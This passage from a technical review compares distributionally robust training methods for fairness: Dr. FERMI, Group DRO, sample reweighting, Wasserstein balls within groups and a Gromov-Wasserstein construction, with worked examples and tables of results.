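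A model can also appear robust on this test because it approves almost nobody or almost everybody. Suppose a deterministic classifier approves a share $r$ of both groups, and the adversary can change each weight by a fraction $\delta$. The adversary can then move each group's approval rate by $\delta\min(r,1-r)$, in opposite directions. With $\delta=0.2$, the gap grows from zero to 20 points if $r$ is 50%, but to only 4 points if $r$ is 10%. Such extreme approval rates could explain part of both the slower growth and the lost accuracy.

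### Norm balls around a dependence measure

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, let the adversary change a summary of the predictions instead of the data. The summary is a matrix with one row per prediction and one column per group:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P(\hat Y=i,\,A=j)}{\sqrt{P(\hat Y=i)\,P(A=j)}}$$

The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The largest singular value of $M$ is always 1, and the others are all zero when predictions are independent of the group. The sum of the others' squares is the dependence measure, exponential Rényi mutual information. An earlier method, FERMI, adds this measure to the loss as a penalty. Dr. FERMI instead adds the largest value the measure can take when the vector of singular values moves by up to $\varepsilon$ in a chosen norm.

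For yes-or-no predictions, there is only one singular value besides the 1. Call it $\sigma$. With two groups, it is the correlation between prediction and group:

$$\sigma=|r_A-r_B|\sqrt{\frac{p_A\,p_B}{r(1-r)}}$$

where $r$ is the overall approval rate, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the groups' rates, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ their shares. If groups with shares of 80% and 20% have approval rates of 50% and 30%, $\sigma$ is about 0.16.

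The ordinary penalty is $\sigma^2$, whose slope falls to zero as the gap closes. For the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms, the worst case is $(\sigma+\varepsilon)^2$ plus a constant, and its slope never falls below $2\varepsilon$. For the $L_2$ norm, the published formula gives $(\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}+\varepsilon)^2$, which for small gaps is roughly a constant plus $(1+\varepsilon)\sigma^2$. In each case, the ball strengthens the penalty on the gap in the training data but contains no information about which changes in the population are likely.

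The $L_2$ version works with small batches of data because the identity $\sqrt z=\min_{\alpha>0}\frac12(\alpha z+1/\alpha)$ turns the penalty into an average over examples, so each batch gives an unbiased gradient. For any batch size, the algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\delta^5$ to reach a point where the gradient is smaller than $\delta$, so halving $\delta$ takes 32 times as many steps. The resulting model is not guaranteed to be the best possible one.

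Baharlouei and Razaviyayn also state that for any shift, some penalty strength and radius will keep the demographic parity gap below any chosen level in the new population. The lender example used for ROAD contradicts this. Suppose the approval rates in that example are the true repayment rates. They differ by 20 points between the groups at each age, but in opposite directions, so the groups have the same overall rate. A model that predicts these rates exactly has the lowest possible loss and no overall gap, so it is optimal at every penalty strength and radius. If all later applicants are young, its gap is 20 points. The published proof keeps the training gap small and then enlarges the ball until it contains the new population. But the worst-case gap over the ball grows with the radius, so it does not stay small.

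### From one state to fifty

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn trained models to predict income on American census data from California and tested them on 50 states, with four groups defined by race and sex. They tuned every method to a 2-point gap in true positive rates on the training data. The test figures are averages over the states.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test gap in true positive rates |
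|---|---|---|---|
| FERMI, no ball | 73.8% | 70.2% | 5.1 points |
| Dr. FERMI, $L_1$ | 73.5% | 70.1% | 3.9 points |
| Dr. FERMI, $L_2$ | 73.1% | 69.7% | 3.5 points |
| Dr. FERMI, $L_\infty$ | 73.6% | 69.9% | 3.6 points |
| Dr. FERMI, $L_1$, with CVaR loss | 74.2% | 70.9% | 4.7 points |

Three older methods had gaps of 6.5 to 13.5 points. The uncertainty balls reduced the average gap in other states by up to a third compared with FERMI and lowered accuracy by at most half a point, but no method kept the gap at 2 points. Replacing the average loss with CVaR raised accuracy but undid part of the improvement in fairness.

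The differences between the norms probably mean little. For yes-or-no predictions, the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ penalties have the same gradient, so the 0.3-point difference between them must come from tuning or from the optimisation. FERMI with a stronger penalty might also have matched the robust versions, although the equal training gaps make this less likely. The researchers suggest tuning the radius and penalty strength on a sample from the new population if one is available, but a developer facing an unknown shift has none.

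In a second set of tests, sex was the only sensitive attribute, and models were trained on data from California, Texas, Utah or Virginia. The $L_2$ version again kept the gap smallest across the 50 states. Models trained on data from Utah, where the gap without a fairness penalty was largest, stayed fairer in other states than models trained on data from Virginia, where it was smallest. A likely reason is that a penalty on the training gap has little to correct in Virginia, even if the model relies on features that produce a large gap in another state.

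## The three kinds of uncertainty set compared

An adversary can change how much each record counts or what it contains, so one expression covers the main uncertainty sets in the earlier sections. Let $z_i=(x_i,a_i,y_i)$ be person $i$'s record, $w_i$ its relative weight and $z_i'$ the altered record. The adversary maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell(\theta;z_i'),\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i=1$$

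under one of three restrictions:

- With group weights, the records stay as they are ($z_i'=z_i$) and $w_i=w_j$ whenever $a_i=a_j$.
- With sample weights, the records also stay as they are, but each $w_i$ can differ, within a chi-squared ball or below a cap.
- With moved samples, every $w_i$ is 1, and changing $z_i$ into $z_i'$ has a cost that the radius limits. (This notation leaves out plans that split a record.)

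Blanchet and colleagues treat the weight as an extra coordinate of each sample. A single transport cost then covers changes to both a record and its weight, so an adversary can alter a record and make it count more at the same time. Weight can pass between people if a separate condition only requires the weights to average one overall. If it requires them to average one for each original record, each person's total weight is fixed and the adversary can only move records.

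### Group weights are tied sample weights

Any set of individual weights can be written as $w_i=u_{a_i}v_i$, where $u_{a_i}$ is the relative weight of the person's group and $v_i$ averages one within each group. If group B's share rises from 20% to 50%, for example, $u_B$ is 2.5 and $u_A$ is 0.625. Group DRO varies $u$ and fixes every $v_i$ at 1, ROAD varies $v$ and fixes $u$ at 1 for every group, and a sample-level ball lets both vary.

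A group-level set with nonnegative weights is therefore a sample-level set with the added condition that everyone in a group has the same relative weight. This condition reduces the adversary's free choices from $n-1$ to $m-1$, where $n$ is the number of people and $m$ is the number of groups. For 100 people in two groups, that is a reduction from 99 to one.

The condition does not change how the chi-squared distance measures a weighting. If the weights are equal within groups, then

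$$\frac1n\sum_i (w_i-1)^2=\sum_g p_g\Bigl(\frac{q_g}{p_g}-1\Bigr)^2$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data and $q_g$ its new weight. At any given radius, the group-level ball around the actual shares thus lies inside the sample-level ball, and its worst case cannot be higher. (FairDRO's ball has equal group weights at its centre, so it lies inside a sample-level ball around data reweighted in the same way, as long as no weight is negative.)

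The worst case can be much lower, though. Hu and colleagues show that with tied weights the variance formula for chi-squared balls becomes

$$R+\sqrt{\rho\sum_g p_g(R_g-R)^2}$$

if no weight turns negative, where $R$ is the average loss. Only differences between groups contribute to the penalty. In the 100-person example, the square root of the sum is 8 points. At a radius of 4 the worst case is 14% + 2 × 8% = 30%, which is also the Group DRO objective. Untied weights reach 83% at the same radius.

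Hu and colleagues tested tied weights on categories finer than the classes. In one task, a model sorted images of letters into two classes, and each letter was a category. Under the worst change in the letters' proportions, the error was 52.1% with ordinary training, 60.1% with individual weights and 43.0% with tied weights. Tied weights had the lowest worst-case error on all four datasets of this kind, as expected, since training with them targets this worst case. The more informative result is that individual weights did worse than ordinary training on all four. Tied weights also raised the average error on the letters from 17.5% to 34.2%.

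### Why an objective without labels cannot target parity

If a training objective uses people's inputs and outcomes but not their groups, shuffling only the group labels among the people doesn't change the objective's value for any model. Each person's loss under a given model stays the same, and the adversary has the same weightings or movements to choose from. The shuffle therefore gives no reason to select a different model, even though the gap between the groups depends on who belongs to which group.

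In the 100-person example, the model misjudges 14 people, 8 in group A and 6 in group B. If three misjudged members of B swapped group labels with three correctly judged members of A, the error rates would become 13.75% for A and 15% for B, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 1.25. If instead all 14 misjudged people belonged to B, its error rate would be 70% and A's would be zero. An objective that ignores group labels gives the model the same score in all three cases, so it cannot measure parity between A and B.

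The same invariance explains why label-blind bounds can be so loose. They must hold for every possible labelling, including the worst one, so the CVaR bound for this example is 70%.

A label-blind method could guarantee parity between two named groups by guaranteeing it between all possible groups. Wang and colleagues, who developed VFair, prove that this requires approximately the same loss for everyone. If any two people have different losses, the group of people with above-average losses has a higher average loss than everyone else. By the same reasoning, demographic parity between all possible groups requires the same decision for everyone, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

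A smaller gap could still arise as a by-product. Real groups differ in their inputs, and if the hard cases are mostly in one group, extra weight on hard cases will help that group. ARL's one-point improvement on the Adult data may be an example.

Nor does the argument apply once group labels enter the objective. They can do so in three places:

- In the loss, as in Taskesen and colleagues' equal-opportunity penalty.
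- In a constraint, as in Mandal and colleagues' requirement that the gap stay below a limit under every reweighting.
- In the transport cost, if the price of moving one record to another depends on the groups or on features that reveal them.

Labels can also enter when a developer chooses between trained models, as with DORO, which is label-blind in training only.

An auditor without group labels faces a related problem. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) considers the case where one dataset links decisions to a proxy, such as an address, and another links the proxy to group membership. Many different gaps between groups are generally consistent with both datasets. For example, if half the residents of a neighbourhood belong to group B and a lender approves half of all residents, B's approval rate there could be anything from 0%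 to 100%. The paper computes the exact range of possible gaps, which narrows as the proxy becomes more informative.

### The three sets side by side

| | Group weights | Sample weights | Moved samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | One relative weight per group | One relative weight per person | The contents of the records |
| Group labels in training | Needed | Not needed | Needed only if the loss, constraint or cost uses them |
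| What training minimises | The worst group's loss, or the mean group loss plus a penalty on differences between groups | The average of the highest losses, or the average loss plus a penalty on differences between people | For linear models, roughly the average loss plus a penalty on large coefficients |
| What the worst case bounds | The loss under every allowed mix of the named groups | The loss of every group above a minimum share, named or not | The loss in every population within the radius |
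| How to choose the radius | None for Group DRO; for a ball, by how much average loss a smaller gap is worth | From the smallest share to protect, or from the sampling error | From the likely measurement error, the sample size or validation data |
| Typical failure | Overfitting to small groups; harm to unnamed subgroups | Too much weight on outliers; uninformative predictions | Smaller coefficients but no smaller gap |
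| 100-person example (average error 14%) | 30%, with all the weight on B | 83% at radius 4, with 38% of the weight on B | Depends on people's distances from the decision boundary |

None of these bounds limits the difference between two groups. A chi-squared ball over group weights comes closest, but training trades off its penalty against the mean loss, so a gap can remain.

The choice between group and sample weights also depends on what the developer knows. A developer who gives every sample in a group the same weight assumes that only the mix of groups will change. If that assumption is right, the uncertainty set leaves out only implausible populations, but if not, it may leave out the population that the model later serves.

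### What group weights leave out

A group-level adversary can change how many people come from group B but not what the members of B are like. The recorded members are assumed to represent the whole group, which is risky when few are recorded. In the 100-person example, group DRO puts all its weight on B, although B's error rate of 30% is estimated from 20 people and has a standard error of about 10 points, compared with about 3 for A.

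*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* covers an extreme case, in which only five training scans came from women with squamous cell cancer. With a high learning rate and little data, the group weights can collapse onto a single hard group. To prevent this, the paper adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality.

Even when a model fits a small group well, that group's training examples may differ from the people the model is later used on. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, trained classifiers on the celebrity photographs after removing blond men with glasses from the training data. In the test data, all the blond men wore glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 59.8%, from 89.3% on the original data. No mixture of the training groups contains a blond man with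 glasses, so the adversary could not prepare the model for this change.

Group weights also don't account for unlisted subgroups. Suppose half of group B is young and half is old, with 3 errors among the 10 people in each half. A new model makes no errors on the old members and 5 on the young ones. B's error rate falls from 30% to 25%, an improvement under Group DRO, but the young members' rate rises from 30% to 50%. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves more generally that if the list of groups is incomplete, Group DRO either fails to improve on ordinary training for some omitted group or allows a solution that is worse for it.

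Overlapping groups cause a similar problem. A model can have a 20% error rate for men, women, Black people and white people, yet a 40% rate for Black women and white men and no errors for Black men and white women. Making every intersection its own group fixes this, but the new groups are smaller, which makes the first problem worse. Neither finer nor coarser groups are always better. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), some groupings made Group DRO fairer than ordinary training, while others lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap.

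### A Wasserstein ball inside each group

One response is to let the adversary change the people within each group as well as the mix of groups. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a method called GC-DRO, which does this by giving each group a weight and each sample a further weight within its group. In the notation above, both $u$ and $v$ vary. But reweighting cannot produce a blond man with glasses if the data contain none.

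Moving samples can, at least in principle. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, put a Wasserstein ball around each group's data and train for the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g\ \sup_{Q_g:\,W(Q_g,\hat P_g)\le\varepsilon_g}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}[\ell_\theta]$$

Here $\hat P_g$ is the training data of group $g$ and $\varepsilon_g$ is the radius of its ball. The inner step finds the distribution in each group's ball with the highest loss, and the outer step puts the weight on whichever group then has the highest loss. If every radius is zero, this is Group DRO.

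For logistic regression with fixed labels, the inner step over a Wasserstein ball adds a norm penalty, so group $g$'s loss becomes $R_g+\varepsilon_g\|\beta\|_*$. If all the radii are equal, the penalty is the same for every group, and the method reduces to Group DRO with an ordinary penalty on large coefficients. The penalty differs between groups only if the radii do, as when small groups get larger ones. In a neural network, even equal radii can affect groups differently, because small changes to the inputs may raise the loss more in one group than in another.

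The worst case over each ball is intractable for neural networks, so Konti and colleagues replace the radius with a price $\gamma$ on movement. The adversary then looks for the altered record $z'$ that maximises $\ell(\theta;z')-\gamma\,c(z,z')$. Training works as follows:

1. Start with each group's weight at its share of the data.
2. Copy every training record and change the copy by 100 small gradient steps that raise its loss minus the price of moving.
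3. Average these penalised losses within each group.
4. Update the group weights from these averages, as in Group DRO.
5. Take one gradient step on the model, using the altered records and the new group weights, and return to step 2.

The experiments repeated this loop 200 times, so each training record went through 20,000 small changes. Group DRO needs none of them.

Konti and colleagues used the Adult income data, with six groups defined by race (white, Black or other) and income class. They made all education levels equally common in the training data but kept the natural proportions in the test data. The table gives averages over ten runs. Average accuracy counts the six groups equally, and the range is the difference between the best and worst groups.

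| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 54.7% | 8.2% | 91.5 points |
| Wasserstein, no groups | 51.7% | 2.9% | 97.1 points |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% | 25.7 points |
| Wasserstein ball in each group | 71.5% | 61.3% | 19.3 points |

The first two methods evidently predicted a low income for almost everyone, which is right for nearly all members of three groups and wrong for nearly all of the other three. Group weights corrected most of this imbalance. Adding the balls raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.2 points. The spread across runs was 3.9 points for Group DRO and 6.1 for the new method, so with ten runs each, the gain is probably real. The narrower range is less certain, because its spreads across runs were 7.9 and 9.3 points.

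The range is also a weak measure of racial parity. It can compare low-income white people with high-income Black people, so part of it may reflect that one income class is harder to predict. The conditional accuracy gap would have separated this effect from differences between races.

A second test varied the share of highly educated people from 10% to 90%. The new method's worst-group accuracy stayed between 60% and 63%, and its range stayed between 18 and 22 points. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was about 40% to 45%, down from 56.1% in the first test.

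It is unclear how much of the lead comes from the balls. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% for every $\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 8, although a high $\gamma$ should make the adversary move records much less and the method behave more like Group DRO. The comparison also leaves out Group DRO with the strong regularisation that Sagawa and colleagues found essential. The theory does not resolve the question, because the convergence proof requires $\gamma$ to exceed a constant that depends on the smoothness of the loss, and the best result used $\gamma=0.0001$. Even where the proof applies, halving the error tolerance can take 64 times as many steps.

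Jo and colleagues published a similar method a month later, with two useful differences. First, the radius is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size. A group a hundred times smaller therefore gets a ball ten times as wide. Second, the adversary changes the network's internal representation of an image instead of its pixels, and takes only one gradient step.

In the test with blond men in glasses, this method raised worst-group accuracy from Group DRO's 59.8% to 72.1%, while average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.3%. On coloured digits, where the rare group's test images were rotated by 90 degrees, it scored 71.8% against 65.9%, although Group DRO's results varied by about 8 points between runs. On Waterbirds, it led by 2 points when the rare group contained waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. Without such shifts, the two methods were within about a point of each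 other on all three datasets. The balls therefore seem most useful when a small group changes between training and testing, but the 72.1% for blond men in glasses is still far below the 90.4% the method reached on the original photographs. Like Group DRO, both hybrids aim to help the worst-off group, and neither penalises gaps between groups.

### Recovering Group DRO from a transport-based set

The hybrids combine group weights with transport. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, obtain Group DRO from a transport-based set alone. Their set uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares two collections of points by the distances within each collection. It needs no cost for moving a point from one collection to the other. Its square is

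$$\min_\pi\ \sum_{i,j}\sum_{k,l}\bigl(d_{ij}-d'_{kl}\bigr)^2\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the first collection, $d'_{kl}$ is the distance between $k$ and $l$ in the second, and $\pi_{ik}$ is the share of probability that the plan matches between $i$ and $k$. The distance is zero if some plan preserves every distance between matched points.

To recover Group DRO, suppose every group has $n$ members, with $n$ at least 2. The construction has three parts:

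1. The reference collection has $n$ equally likely points, each at distance 1 from all the others.
2. Among the people in the data, two members of the same group are at distance 1, and two members of different groups are at distance 2.
3. The radius is zero, so the adversary may choose only distributions that reproduce the reference distances exactly.

Such a distribution must spread its probability equally over $n$ people who are all at distance 1 from each other. People from different groups are too far apart, so the $n$ people must be one whole group. The adversary therefore picks the group with the highest average loss. The set contains no mixtures of groups, but adding them would not change the worst case, because a mixture's average loss is never higher than that of its worst group.

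If the distance between any two people is 1 whatever their groups, any $n$ people qualify. The adversary then picks the $n$ people with the highest losses, and the result is CVaR. For example, suppose group A has three people with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and group B has three with losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The worst case is B's average, 0.5, if the distance includes group labels, and the average of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which is 0.7, if it doesn't. The two objectives differ only in whether the metric includes the labels, as expected from the invariance argument.

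The condition on group sizes matters. In the 100-person example, the same construction with $n=20$ still allows group B as a whole, but it also allows any 20 members of A. The adversary can pick 20 that include all 8 misjudged members, which gives an error of 40%, so A would look worse off than B. With $n=80$, group B is too small to qualify.

Chen and colleagues present this to show how much their framework can express, not as a better way to train fair models. Gromov-Wasserstein problems are NP-hard in general, whereas Group DRO needs little more computation than ordinary training. Their experiments cover clustering and placing centres on a graph. A radius above zero would admit distributions that only roughly resemble a single group, which might suit groups with blurred boundaries, but they did not test this for fairness.
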